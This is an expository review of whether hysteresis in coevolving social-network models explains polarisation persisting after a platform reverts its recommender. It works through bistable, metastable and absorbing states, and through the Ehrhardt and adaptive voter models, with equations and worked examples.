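# Hysteresis in coevolving social networks and the persistence of polarisation after a recommender is changed

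## What hysteresis would have to explain

Hysteresis is the dependence of a system's state on the path that led to it. Iron, for example, stays magnetised after the strong magnetic field that magnetised it is removed. Some models of social networks also show hysteresis, so it might explain why removing an algorithm that divided users would fail to reunite them. Suppose a platform changes the algorithm that picks posts for its users. Over the next year, people follow more accounts they agree with, drop some they disagree with, and settle into two camps. The company then brings the old algorithm back, but the two camps remain.

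At least one real experiment has found this kind of asymmetry. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report that switching X users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their political opinions, while switching other users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

How to undo persistent polarisation depends on why it persists. If people are merely slow to unfollow, it will fade with time. If the cause is hysteresis, waiting won't help, and the company would have to push its algorithm well past the old setting or change the network directly. Ecologists have debated the same two explanations for decades, because some lakes stay murky after the pollution that clouded them has fallen, and much of the vocabulary below comes from ecology.

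### Ties, opinions and the recommender

A tie is a lasting connection between two users, such as a follow or a friendship. Exposure is the content a user sees at a given moment, whether or not they have a tie to its author. An algorithm can change exposure overnight, but a tie stays until somebody removes it.

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form or keep ties. For example, two parents who both cycle to the school gate start talking and swap numbers. Social influence is the change in a person's opinion or behaviour caused by the people they are tied or exposed to. If one of the parents joins a campaign for a cycle lane and this leads the other to sign the petition a month later, a tie that formed because they were similar has made them more similar.

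A coevolving network, or adaptive network, is one whose ties and whose members' opinions or behaviour each change the other. Berner, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Dynamical Networks*, separate it from a network whose ties follow a timetable of their own. A teacher who draws lots for the seating plan each term changes who talks to whom, but the pupils' opinions play no part in the draw. If the pupils choose their own seats, sit with those they agree with, and come to agree with those they sit beside, the network coevolves. With x for the opinions and l for the ties, the general form is a pair of equations:

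dx/dt = f(x, l) and dl/dt = h(x, l)

In the lottery classroom, x does not appear in the equation for the ties. When x appears in both equations, a small lean towards one's own side can grow by itself. *Phenomenological Models of Socio-Economic Network Dynamics* (Ehrhardt, Marsili and Vega-Redondo) showed that this kind of feedback loop is enough to produce hysteresis in a model network.

A recommender is an algorithm that intervenes in this loop, through either feed ranking or link recommendation. Link recommendation acts on ties directly by suggesting whom to connect with, as in a list of people you may know. Feed ranking acts on exposure by choosing which posts a user sees, and it affects ties only when the user follows someone they found in the feed. Designers of link recommenders often start from people's existing habits. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations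 to counter extreme polarization* (2026) names homophily and triadic closure (the tendency of two friends of the same person to become friends themselves). A recommender built on these habits would strengthen a loop that already existed.

The word polarisation has at least three meanings, and *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) describes how political scientists distinguish them. Opinion polarisation means that opinions are far apart, as in a town where half the residents want the high street closed to cars, the other half want more parking, and hardly anyone is in between. Affective polarisation is dislike of the other side. Two neighbours may differ only a little on parking and still not want their children to marry across party lines. Network segregation means that there are few ties across camps, as in a canteen where the two sides eat at separate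 tables, whether or not they disagree about much.

These three can change separately. In the simulations in *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), when social influence and the making of new ties are about equally strong, a recommender that matches users by opinion makes the network segregate before opinions spread apart. Gauthier and colleagues found a change in policy opinions but none in affective polarisation. Reverting a recommender could therefore restore one of the three without changing another, so anyone claiming that "polarisation persisted" needs to specify which of them persisted.

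### A dial that tips at 5 and releases at 2

A platform could have a dial, numbered from 0 to 10, that sets how strongly its recommender favours similar users. The dial is a control parameter, a setting that someone changes from outside the system. It starts at 3, and the network is mixed. Turning it up to 4 gives users slightly more ties within their own camp. Turning it up to 5 makes the camps separate abruptly. This makes 5 a tipping point, the value of the control parameter at which the system jumps to another state.

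Alarmed, the company turns the dial back to 4 and then to 3, where it began, but the camps remain. They dissolve only when the dial reaches 2. At any setting between 2 and 5, the network has two stable states, which is called bistability, and its history determines which one it is in. This is hysteresis because the network tips at a different setting on the way up than on the way down.

A single equation can do all of this:

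dx/dt = 3x − x³ + (4/3)(c − 3.5)

Here c is the dial, and x is now one number for the whole network's state, negative when it is mixed and positive when it is divided. The term 3x represents the loop between ties and opinions, which reinforces a lean in either direction. The term −x³ stops the lean from growing without limit, and the last term is the recommender's push. At c = 3 the right-hand side is zero for three values of x, roughly −1.83, 0.23 and 1.61. The lowest is a stable mixed state and the highest a stable divided state. The middle value is the border between them. A network just below it moves to the mixed state, and one just above it moves to the divided state. As c rises, the border moves towards the mixed state until the two meet and vanish at c = 5. As c falls, the border moves towards the divided state, and those two meet and vanish at c = 2.

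Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, picture the stable states as valleys and the system as a ball. Turning the dial reshapes the ground, but moves the ball to the other valley only when its own has flattened out. A hard enough kick can also send the ball over the hill between them without any turn of the dial. With the dial left at 3, a bitter election could divide the network, and a kick in the other direction could reunite it. Scheffer and Carpenter describe a flooded English gravel pit where a temporary cut in the number of fish was enough to turn murky water clear for the long term.

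The strength of the loop determines how wide the gap is. Replacing 3x with x moves the tipping points to about 3.8 and 3.2. The network still shows hysteresis, but returning the dial to 3 now restores the mixed state. Without the term, every setting has just one resting state.

### Persistence without hysteresis

The most ordinary alternative to hysteresis is slow recovery. The reverted network would have only one stable state, the mixed one, but its relaxation time, the time it takes to return after a disturbance, would be longer than anyone has observed it. In the coevolving network of *Dynamic opinion updating with endogenous networks* (2024), opinions can polarise for a while and still end in consensus. They approach consensus most slowly during the polarised phase, so an observer at that point would see very little movement. Temporary states can also last for years outside models. Lake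 Zwemlust in the Netherlands stayed clear and full of plants for six years after managers altered its fish stock, then began to slip back. Scheffer and Carpenter cite it as a warning against declaring a new stable state too early.

A metastable state lasts a long time but eventually ends without any outside change. The system barely drifts until a run of chance events carries it out of that state, whereas in slow recovery it drifts steadily, even if only slightly. In *The role of voting intention in public opinion polarization* (2019), a simulated population of one million settles into a polarised plateau, with the share of each opinion almost constant, and then collapses into agreement at one extreme.

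A population can take extremely long to reach consensus. *Lack of consensus in social systems* (Benczik, Benczik and colleagues, 2007) models voters with two possible opinions who adopt the majority view among those they have ties to. The ties keep changing, and two voters have a tie with probability p if they agree and 1 − p if they disagree. When p is above one half, so that voters mostly talk to their own side, the shares of the two opinions stay where they began unless one side started with a large enough majority. When p is below one half and neither side starts far ahead, the population stays near an even split. Both states are metastable in any finite population, and their lifetime grows exponentially with the number of voters. For 1,000 voters and p = 0.3, consensus may take 10³⁶ individual changes of opinion.

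When a state lasts that long, it makes no practical difference whether it is metastable or stable, and definitions of stability tend to reflect this. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026), in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, count a state as stable if it attracts the system and persists, without major disturbance, over the timescales that matter for the ecosystem. For a platform, those timescales are presumably years, so a divided network that would last a century counts as stable for any practical purpose, while one that would break up by itself in eighteen months does not.

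An absorbing state is one that a model cannot leave under its own rules. Consensus is absorbing in the model of Benczik and colleagues, because once everybody agrees nobody is left to spread the other opinion. A divided network can be absorbing too. If users form ties only with people they already agree with and listen only to people they have ties to, two fully separated camps can never rejoin. The camps outlast the recommender, as they would under hysteresis, but there is no release at 2 or at any other setting. An absorbing state in a model often reflects what its designer left out, such as people changing jobs, marrying or getting bored.

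### The up-and-down test

An experimenter can separate these cases by sweeping the setting up and then down, starting from both states, and waiting long enough at each step. For the imaginary dial, this would give the following results.

| Why the camps persist at 3 | Hold the dial at 3 and wait | Turn the dial down to 1 | Start one mixed and one divided network at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | They stay | They dissolve | The two stay different |
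| Slow recovery | They fade gradually | They fade, perhaps faster | The two converge |
| Metastable state | They stay, then break up at an unpredictable time | They may break up sooner | The two stay different until the break-up |
| Absorbing state | They stay | They stay | The divided one never reunites |

The sweep has to be slow. Scheffer and Carpenter point out that a system will trace something like a hysteresis loop whenever it responds more slowly than the setting changes. Repeating the sweep at half the speed is a useful check, because a loop caused by lag will shrink, while one caused by two stable states will keep most of its width. The sweep also has to go clearly past the tipping point, because change is very slow close to it. In the equation above, the division in a network takes roughly three times as long to disappear at a setting of 1.99 as at 1.9.

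Starting from both states also guards against mistaking faster division for hysteresis. If a fresh, mixed network placed at 3 divides too, the camps would have formed under the old recommender anyway, and the new one only made them form sooner. If the two networks stay different, they must do so for long enough to rule out what *Community assembly* describes as alternative transient states, in which communities differ because of their histories but neither has settled yet.

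To count an ecological state as stable, Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, required it to last until all its original members had died and been replaced. The nearest equivalent on a platform might be the time in which most ties have had a fair chance to lapse or be replaced. Even in ecology, few experiments meet such a standard. Of the 35 that Schröder and colleagues reviewed, 13 demonstrated two stable states, 8 demonstrated their absence and 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found two stable states, compared with three of the nine in the field. Only one experiment, on baker's yeast, completed the full up-and-down sweep.

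Those figures are a reason for modest expectations about social networks, where nobody outside the company controls the setting and an election or a change of owner can interrupt the sweep. Without a sweep, researchers must rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden jump in a time series or a population that falls into two distinct clusters. Scheffer and Carpenter treat these only as hints. A system with a single stable state can also jump at a threshold, then jump back at the same threshold when the setting is reversed.

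### Four conditions

Hysteresis in a coevolving network explains why polarisation outlasts a recommender only if all of the following are true of the same network and the same kind of polarisation:

1. The recommender raised polarisation.
2. The polarisation outlasted the change back to the earlier recommender.
3. Two stable states exist at the reverted setting.
4. The loop between ties and opinions is what keeps both of them stable.

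Evidence from models, experiments and platforms has to be assessed against each condition separately, because a result that settles one condition often has no bearing on the others. For example, a model that has two stable states at every setting its designer tries is not evidence that any real feed has polarised its users.

It is hard to establish that the recommender raised polarisation, because platforms tend to change their algorithms while politics is changing too. If the divisions came from an election campaign, their survival after the old recommender is restored needs no special explanation. Showing persistence requires measuring the same quantity before the change, during it and after the reversal. A return to the old mix of posts shows only that exposure recovered, which follows almost by definition from the reversal.

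There must be two stable states at the particular setting to which the platform returned. Hysteresis at other settings is not enough, as the weakened version of the equation showed. *Experimental support for alternative attractors on coral reefs* reports a natural example from a field experiment around Moorea in French Polynesia, where the amount of seaweed followed a hysteresis loop as grazing by animals varied. Grazing in the lagoon was within the range where seaweed could persist, but grazing on the outer reef was outside it, so seaweed there was not a lasting alternative to coral despite the loop.

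Scheffer and Carpenter require the control parameter to be external, meaning that the system does not alter it, or alters it only very slowly. A recommender that learns from clicks only partly meets this requirement. The company can restore last year's code, but the clicks it learns from now come from a divided population, so the restored recommender may go on favouring similar users more strongly than it did the first time. The dial would then read 3 while the actual push was nearer 4, and the polarisation would persist partly because its cause was still present.

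The condition about the loop is the hardest to check. In models made of ordinary differential equations, two stable states require a positive feedback loop, a result that René Thomas conjectured and Christophe Soulé proved in 2003. Paige and colleagues define such a loop as a closed chain of effects whose signs multiply to a positive. Two negative effects can form one, as when contact with the other camp reduces hostility and hostility reduces contact. But Scheffer and Carpenter stress that positive feedback creates alternative states only when it is strong enough, so evidence that homophily and social influence both operate on a platform does not establish that the platform has two stable states.

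Opinions and ties can both persist without the loop between them being responsible. A user might keep an opinion out of habit and keep old follows because they don't bother to remove them, without either sustaining the other. In a simulation, a researcher can simply freeze the ties and see whether opinions recover, then freeze the opinions and see whether the ties do. This is much harder to test in platform data, because homophily, triadic closure and social influence all produce dense clusters of like-minded people. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* describes separating these mechanisms as particularly difficult for that reason.

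## A solvable model in which similarity makes ties and ties make similarity

In 2006, Ehrhardt and colleagues built a family of models of the feedback loop between ties and similarity, one of which can be solved exactly in a few lines of algebra. That model has two stable states over a range of settings, which makes it one of the clearest cases of hysteresis in a coevolving network. But neither state is a polarised society, so the model is limited in what it can explain about a recommender.

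### How people meet and lose touch

The model follows a population of n people. Each person meets someone drawn at random from the whole population at an average rate η (eta). If the two are similar enough, they form a tie. Otherwise, they form one only with a small probability ε (epsilon). Every tie ends at an average rate λ (lambda), however similar the two people still are. If time is measured in years, λ is 1 and η is 3, then on average a tie lasts a year and each person has six meetings a year, three that they start and three that others start with them.

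The number of ties stops changing when new ones form as fast as old ones end. Let k be the average number of ties per person, or average degree, and let P be the probability that two people drawn at random are similar. The balance is then

k = (2η/λ) × [ε + (1 − ε)P]

Only the ratio of η to λ matters here, so meeting people twice as often has the same effect as keeping ties for twice as long.

Social influence makes tied people more alike, so P depends on the ties. A network with more ties has more similar pairs, and similar pairs form more ties. Over some range of η, this feedback gives the equation two stable solutions, one with few ties and little similarity and one with many ties and much similarity. If people ignored their contacts when they changed, P would not depend on the ties, and each value of η would give only one value of k. There would then be no hysteresis, and a platform that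 raised η and then lowered it again would get its old network back.

Ehrhardt and colleagues wanted to explain why some real networks grow suddenly, survive when conditions get worse, and differ widely between places with similar conditions. They mention research partnerships between firms, which grew tenfold between 1975 and 1985, and Silicon Valley, whose dense collaboration network got it through the computer industry's crisis in the 1980s. Another example is city neighbourhoods where crime has taken hold and vigorous social programmes achieve little. De Martino and Marsili (2008), in *On the role of volatility in the evolution of social networks*, rightly call this kind of evidence anecdotal, because in none of these cases did anyone raise and lower a measured η.

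### Four meanings of "similar"

The rules leave open what makes two people similar, and Ehrhardt and colleagues tried several answers.

In the simplest version, two people count as similar if any chain of ties connects them, as when a builder gets work only from people who can ask around about him. In a sparse network, two random people almost never have such a chain between them, so P is close to zero and the average degree is 2ηε/λ. When the degree reaches 1, at η/λ = 1/(2ε), a giant component forms, which is a single connected group containing a sizeable share of the population. Its members can form ties with each other freely, and the degree jumps. With ε = 0.2, the jump comes at η/λ = 2.5. In simulations of 20,000 people that started from both sparse and dense networks, the dense networks stayed dense well below that value.

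The chain can be of any length. If only friends of friends counted as similar, the chance that two random people qualify would be roughly 1/n, so the effect would disappear in a large population.

Another version gives each person a level of expertise. People occasionally copy the highest level among their contacts and add a random change of their own, and they form ties easily only with people whose level is close to theirs. In a sparse network, the levels drift apart and few ties form. In a dense network, high levels spread quickly and everyone's level stays similar, so ties keep forming. Expertise also grows much faster in the dense network.

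In the version closest to a model of opinions, people move to the mean of their contacts' positions instead of copying the best, again with a random change added. In a dense network, this keeps opinions within a narrow band, so most pairs are similar enough to form ties. Opinions scatter as the network becomes sparser, and their spread within the connected group grows without limit as the average degree falls towards 1. The dense state therefore collapses abruptly instead of just thinning out.

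In the last version each person has one of q possible attributes, such as a language, a social norm or a technical standard, and two people can form a tie only if theirs match. Here ε is zero, because strangers will sometimes match by luck. People revise their attribute by looking at their contacts, choosing attribute x with a probability proportional to

exp(β × number of contacts who have x)

With β = 0, agents ignore their contacts, and with a very large β they always go along with the majority, so 1/β measures the noise in their choices. Noise delays the jump to a dense network as η rises. With ten attributes and λ = 1, the sparse state can last until η = 5 without noise, and until about η = 12.8 when 1/β is 0.5. *Emergence and resilience of social networks*, an earlier account of the same models by Ehrhardt, Marsili and Vega-Redondo, reports a similar hysteresis loop when the noise is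 raised and then lowered while η and λ stay fixed.

### Solving the version without noise

In an example with q messaging apps, each person uses exactly one, and two people can form a tie only if they use the same one. People switch to whatever app their contacts use. Someone with no contacts has no reason to prefer any app, so they keep picking at random.

Ties form only between users of the same app, so anyone with a tie already uses the same app as all their contacts and has no reason to switch. Only isolated people change apps, which makes the model solvable.

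Let f be an app's share of the population. Its users meet someone at a total rate of 2η, and a fraction f of those meetings are with users of the same app, so they gain ties at rate 2ηf and lose each one at rate λ. The number of ties per user follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for a count of independent chance events, with mean

c = 2ηf/λ

The probability that a user has no ties at all is therefore e^(−c).

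For the shares to stay constant, each app must lose as many users as it gains. The people leaving an app are isolated users who picked another one, and the people arriving are isolated users from elsewhere who picked this one. As the picks are random, the flows balance only if every app has the same number of isolated users. That number is proportional to f × e^(−c), and f is proportional to c, so the condition is that

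c × e^(−c) is the same for every app.

As c increases from zero, this quantity rises to a peak at c = 1 and then falls. Any value below the peak therefore belongs to two different values of c, one below 1 and one above. An app is either small, with fewer than one tie per user, or large, with more than one, and all small apps are the same size, as are all large ones. The shares also have to add up to one, so the values of c must add up to 2η/λ. With m large apps this gives

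m × c(large) + (q − m) × c(small) = 2η/λ

Not all of these solutions are stable. If a small app gains a few users by chance, it ends up with more isolated users, and they leave again. A large app that gains a few users becomes better connected and has fewer isolated users, so it loses fewer people and keeps growing. Two large apps of equal size are therefore unstable, because as soon as one gets ahead, it draws users away from the other. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that only solutions with no large app or exactly one can be stable.

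In the state without a large app, every app has the same share, so c = 2η/(λq) for all of them. This state is stable when c < 1, which means η < λq/2. The version with chains of ties gives the same threshold. Two unconnected people use the same app with probability 1/q, so 1/q takes the place of ε, and 1/(2ε) becomes q/2.

The state with one large app exists only if η is high enough. For q = 10, the minimum of c(large) + 9 × c(small) is about 4.56, reached at c(large) near 3.3 and c(small) near 0.14. Half of this minimum is the lower tipping point, η = 2.28 when λ = 1.

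### Ten apps, from 3 to 5.5 and back

With ten apps and λ = 1, both states are stable between η = 2.28 and η = 5. Suppose η starts at 3 and the network is sparse. Each app has a tenth of the population, so the average degree is 2 × 3/10 = 0.6.

In the dense state at η = 3, the values of c must add up to 6, and c × e^(−c) must be the same for the large app and the small ones. The solution is c(large) = 5.845 and c(small) = 0.0172. The sum is 5.845 + 9 × 0.0172 = 6.00, and c × e^(−c) is 0.0169 in both cases. The average degree for the whole population weights each app's c by its share, c/6, which gives (5.845² + 9 × 0.0172²)/6, or about 5.7.

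The same setting can thus produce a network with 0.6 ties per person or one with almost ten times as many. Which of them a platform gets depends on where η has been:

| η | Average degree while η rises | Average degree while η falls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| 5.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

As η rises from 3, the degree grows slowly until it reaches 1 at η = 5, then jumps to about 10. At η = 5.5 it is 11. When η returns to 3, the degree falls to 5.7 and stays there. The network becomes sparse again only when η drops below 2.28, about a quarter less than its starting value. At that point the degree falls from about 2.5 to less than 0.5.

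At η = 3 there is also a third solution, in which one app has about 31% of the population and the other nine share the rest equally. This solution is unstable and separates the two stable states. A big enough shock, such as a large employer moving its whole staff to one app, could move the network from one stable state to the other.

This satisfies two of the four conditions for hysteresis to explain persistence: the reverted setting has two stable states, and the loop keeps both stable. It remains to be shown whether either state resembles polarisation.

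### A lasting consensus

At η = 3, about 55% of the people in the sparse network have no ties. The others belong to small clusters, and no app is ahead. In the dense network, about 97% of the population uses the same app, and nearly all of them belong to one connected community. The remaining 3% are scattered across nine apps, and almost all of these people have no ties.

If the apps stood for political opinions, the sparse state would be a population of isolated people divided equally among ten opinions, and the dense state would be a population of people who talk a great deal and agree. Neither state has two camps, and raising η and lowering it again would leave a lasting consensus. Network segregation is complete in both states because the rules allow ties only between users of the same app, so it can't be used to distinguish them either.

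The averaging version has the same limitation. Its dense state is one connected group with opinions close together, and its sparse state is a scatter of opinions with few ties. If a company raised η for a while and then returned it to its original value, its users might remain more alike than before. This would be hysteresis, but it would preserve similarity, whereas critics of recommenders worry about lasting polarisation.

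With two opinions (q = 2), the upper tipping point, λq/2, and the lower one both equal λ, so there is no range of η in which both states are stable, and the change between them is continuous. Just above η = λ, one opinion gets slightly ahead, and when η is 10% above λ, about three quarters of the population hold it. Lowering η takes the split smoothly back to half and half. With three opinions and λ = 1, there is a narrow bistable range, from about 1.37 to 1.5. The range widens as q grows because the upper tipping point rises in proportion to q and the lower one only with the logarithm of q. Hysteresis in this model therefore depends on a population having many incompatible attributes to choose from, which may be a fair description of technical standards or slang but is a poor one of a two-party system.

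Ehrhardt and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their model's stable states have one giant component or none, while many real populations consist of several communities with hardly any ties between them. They give political opinion as an example and infer that "there must be a specific mechanism which is responsible for such a polarization".

### Several large communities that take ages to merge

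The model can temporarily produce something that looks like polarisation. Ehrhardt and colleagues simulated 5,000 people with ten attributes and no initial ties. With η = 10 and λ = 1, several large communities formed at once, each with its own attribute. The network stayed in this state for some time before one community took over and the average degree reached the expected value of about 20. With η = 20, the network was still divided when the simulation ended.

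These divided states are unstable but can be extremely slow to end. To move from one community to another, a person must first lose every tie, and someone with many contacts hardly ever does. With two equal communities and an average degree of c inside each, a small imbalance between them grows at the rate

λ × c(c − 1)/(e^c − 1)

The inverse of this growth rate is the time the imbalance takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. For ten attributes and λ = 1, c is about 5.4 at η = 5.5, and the time is roughly nine times the average life of a tie. At η = 10 it is about 245 tie lifetimes. At η = 20 it is about 1.3 million, so if a tie lasts a year on average, the divided network would last longer than any platform.

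This does not explain why camps survive a change of recommender, because lowering η shortens the lifetime of the division. Each community has fewer internal ties, and the lifetime shrinks exponentially. Lowering η from 10 to 5.5 cuts it from 245 tie lifetimes to nine. Below about 3.6, there is no resting state with two equal large communities, not even an unstable one. So a network that had divided in two at 5.5 could not stay divided after a return to 3, and would end up either sparse or with a single dominant community.

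The slow merger is also fragile. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that a little noise in people's choices, or a small chance of forming ties with people who don't match, would make the network converge on one community very quickly. The merger is slow only because nobody switches while they still have a contact and no tie crosses between the communities. Real camps have some defectors and some mixed friendships. If those are enough to dissolve a division in the model, something else must hold the camps apart in reality.

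### Which assumptions carry the result

The theory treats the network as a random graph, so it tracks how many ties people have but ignores who shares friends with whom. Simulations mostly agree with the theory, but in the versions with chains of ties and with averaging, it makes the bistable range too wide near the lower tipping point. That tipping point matters for reverting, so predictions of how far a setting must fall before a dense network dissolves are less reliable than predictions of when one forms. The version without noise avoids this problem because its communities are random graphs, but this is true only because people in it meet at random across the whole population.

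Hysteresis can survive both distance and animosity between people. Ehrhardt, Marsili and Vega-Redondo tested both in *On the rise and fall of networked societies*, using a related model where people also find new ties through friends of friends. In simulations of 1,000 people, the bistable range grew when the chance of meeting fell with the square of the distance. It also grew when ties could turn hostile and discourage people from befriending an enemy's friends. But when grudges lasted far longer than friendships, hostile ties slowly built up in the dense network until it collapsed. The network then rebuilt and collapsed repeatedly, so no state persisted.

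Ehrhardt and colleagues make a more questionable assumption that attributes change much faster than ties, so that opinions, skills or standards have settled by the time the next tie forms or ends. This seems doubtful for political opinions, since people may follow or unfollow an account in seconds but support the same party for decades. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, says that opinions and network structure arguably change on comparable time scales.

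The effect of this assumption depends on the version of the model. With averaging, slowing the change of opinions eventually makes the sudden jump a smooth transition and removes the hysteresis. With copying the best, Ehrhardt and colleagues earlier found hysteresis in simulations where attributes and ties changed at similar speeds. With matching and no noise, the speed cancels out of De Martino and Marsili's equations, so it doesn't affect the resting states. The hysteresis therefore depends on the assumption in the version about opinions, which matters most for polarisation, but not in the version about standards.

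The two stable states are also perfectly stable only in an infinite population. In a finite one, chance can produce a cluster large enough to trigger the jump early. In simulations of 10,000 people with ten attributes, the sparse network sometimes became dense before η reached 5. Early jumps become rarer as the population grows, so they would hardly matter on a platform with millions of users if everyone met everyone else at random. *Networks Emerging in a Volatile World* (Ehrhardt, Marsili and Vega-Redondo, 2008) later analysed this noise separately, distinguishing a long run from an "ultralong" one.

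### When people leave altogether

In the original model, ties end one at a time. On a real platform, people also close their accounts and new people arrive. De Martino and Marsili added this turnover to the version with matching attributes and no noise. Single ties still end at rate 1, but each person also loses all their ties at once at rate α, then picks a new attribute at random, like a newcomer.

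This can remove the hysteresis entirely. For α below 1 there are still two tipping points, but as α approaches 1 the upper one rises without limit and the difference in density between the dominant community and the others shrinks to zero. Above 1, when more ties end because people leave than because single ties lapse, the population stays evenly divided between the attributes at every value of η. In the original model, members of a large community rarely change attribute because they have many ties and are unlikely to lose them all. Having many ties gives no such protection when a person leaves, because leaving ends all of them at once.

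De Martino and Marsili tried the same change in the friends-of-friends model, where even a very small α narrowed the bistable range considerably. They expect the same effect across the whole class of models. User turnover therefore deserves as much attention as tie turnover when considering the effects of reverting a recommender. A platform whose members keep their accounts for years and let old follows lapse one by one is much more likely to show hysteresis than one where people come and go.

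### Later models with groups and hostility

Korbel, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily-based social group formation in a spin-glass self-assembly framework*, found a similar pair of states using a different approach. Their simulated people hold several yes-or-no opinions and can change either an opinion or their group to reduce the stress of disagreeing with the people around them. A setting called temperature represents how willing they are to change. Simulations of 50 people started from either a single like-minded group or a collection of individuals with random opinions. Below a critical temperature, both starting states persisted. Above it, the large group broke up, and lowering the temperature again did not restore it.

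Hysteresis therefore still occurs when the rules change, but again only between one large agreeing group and no group. Korbel and colleagues also found that their model almost perfectly reproduced the sizes of groups in 1,239 days of communication between players of the online game *Pardus*. However, they chose the temperature to fit the data, and a good match to group sizes is not evidence that the groups would fail to re-form after a shock.

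Social balance, the tendency to befriend a friend's friends and dislike a friend's enemies, is one candidate for the missing mechanism. *The effect of social balance on social fragmentation* (Pham, Kondor and colleagues, 2020) combines it with homophily in a model where every tie is either friendly or hostile. Stress comes from disagreeing with a friend or agreeing with an enemy, and from unbalanced triangles, such as two friends who feel differently about a third person. People change opinions or turn friends into enemies, mostly in ways that lower the total stress. When the average number of ties per person exceeds a critical value, the population splits into small groups whose members are friendly to each other and hostile to other groups.

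This produces the separate communities that the model of Ehrhardt and colleagues could not sustain, together with something close to affective polarisation. Pham and colleagues keep the number of ties fixed and let friendships turn hostile, while in the older model ties appear and vanish but are never hostile. The simulated people in Pham and colleagues' model also behave as if they knew the stress of the whole society, which Pham and colleagues concede may not hold in general. *Balance and fragmentation in societies with homophily and social balance* drops that assumption by having each person reduce only their own stress, and the abrupt change from cohesion to fragmentation remains.

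Researchers dispute whether this mechanism explains real polarisation. Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025), in *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, use a model with homophily and social balance to link the rise of polarisation to a doubling in the number of close social connections over two decades. A letter in reply, *More social interactions, more polarization?* (2026), is subtitled "The evidence is not there". Górski, Vaccario and colleagues (2026), in *More connections, higher polarization*, agree that the growth in close friendships is not well established, and think that weak ties have multiplied instead. They argue that status matters more than balance among acquaintances. In their model, calibrated on friendships and enmities in Spanish schools, a strong enough emphasis on status also increases polarisation.

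## Rewiring models in which two camps separate

In the models of Ehrhardt and colleagues, ties end at random, and large communities with different opinions eventually give way to a single community. The adaptive voter model lets people drop a tie because they disagree, and this is enough to split a network into two camps that never rejoin. This permanent split looks like hysteresis but has a different cause and leads to a different prediction about the effect of reverting a recommender.

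### Copy or cut

At each step, the model picks a person at random and then one of that person's contacts. If the two agree, nothing happens. If they disagree, then with probability p the person drops the contact and forms a tie with a random person who shares their opinion. Otherwise, they adopt the contact's opinion. A union member who disagrees with a colleague about a strike, for instance, either adopts the colleague's view or starts having lunch with someone who already agrees with them. A recommender that keeps suggesting like-minded accounts would presumably raise p. A voter model published in 2026 includes link recommendation explicitly.

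The idea goes back to *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, by Holme and Newman (2006). Their version has many opinions, and people who rewire may move any tie, including those to people they agree with. Holme and Newman simulated up to 3,200 people, with an average of four ties each and ten people per opinion. When people mostly copied opinions, most of the population ended up in one community with a single opinion. When they mostly rewired, the population broke into small groups of people who had shared an opinion from the start.

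The transition was continuous and occurred at a rewiring probability of 0.458 ± 0.008. As rewiring increased towards this value, the largest community's share of the population shrank smoothly towards zero. The imaginary dial that tips at 5 and releases at 2 produces a jump at each of those settings, so a continuous transition is an early sign that this kind of hysteresis is absent.

### Counting the ties that cross

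Vazquez, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2007), in *Generic absorbing transition in coevolution dynamics*, reduced the number of opinions to two and let people rewire only ties to people they disagree with. This is the rule described above, and the model can be solved approximately. Let μ (mu) be the average number of ties per person, and ρ (rho) the share of ties that join people with different opinions.

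Suppose these cross ties are rare. Someone who copies a contact from the other camp ends one disagreement but now disagrees with their other μ − 1 contacts, a net gain of μ − 2 cross ties. Someone who rewires removes one cross tie. Cross ties therefore multiply if (1 − p)(μ − 2) is greater than p, and die out if it is smaller. The critical value is

p = (μ − 2)/(μ − 1)

which is 2/3 when people have four ties. The full equation also covers the case where cross ties are common:

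dρ/dt = (2ρ/μ) × [(1 − p)(μ − 1)(1 − 2ρ) − 1]

One unit of time is the time in which each person gets one turn on average.

In simulations of up to 4,000 people with four ties each, the critical value was about 0.38. The theory overestimates this value because it ignores correlations that rewiring creates between ties. It also predicts that denser networks are harder to split. *Opinion dynamics* describes another model that agrees, in which the range of settings that produce a split shrinks as density rises. In that model, the network splits only if people reconnect to others like themselves.

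Below the critical value, a steady share of ties connects people with different opinions, while individuals keep changing their minds. In a finite population this mixed state is metastable. Random fluctuations eventually bring everyone to the same opinion, after a time proportional to the number of people. Above the critical value, the ties between opinions disappear, leaving two camps of roughly equal size. The time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a large network splits above the critical value far sooner than it reaches consensus below it.

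### Why the camps never rejoin

Copying and rewiring both start from a tie between people who hold different opinions. Once no such ties are left, neither can happen at any value of the rewiring probability p, so the split is an absorbing state. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.6 for long enough to split the network and then returns to 0.2, the camps stay separate.

The split is irreversible here even though the system is not bistable. With four ties per person and p = 0.2, the equation has two resting values, ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.29, but only the second is stable. The split network, at ρ = 0, is like a ball balanced on top of a hill, which stays there only as long as nothing disturbs it. If one tie in a thousand crossed between the camps, then according to the equation the network would be halfway back to its old mixture after about eight turns per person.

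A simulation by Vazquez and colleagues comes close to testing for hysteresis. They started networks with only a few cross ties, measured how long activity survived, and found a critical value of about 0.38, the same as from a fully mixed start. With hysteresis, the two values should have differed. The test is not conclusive, because a network with few cross ties may be close to consensus rather than to a split.

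The distinction matters to a company that has gone back to its old recommender and still sees two camps. A few new friendships between the camps would be enough to reunite them in the adaptive voter model once p was below the critical value, but would make no difference under hysteresis. Nearly all real platforms presumably have some ties between their camps, so the model, taken literally, predicts that reverting the recommender would work.

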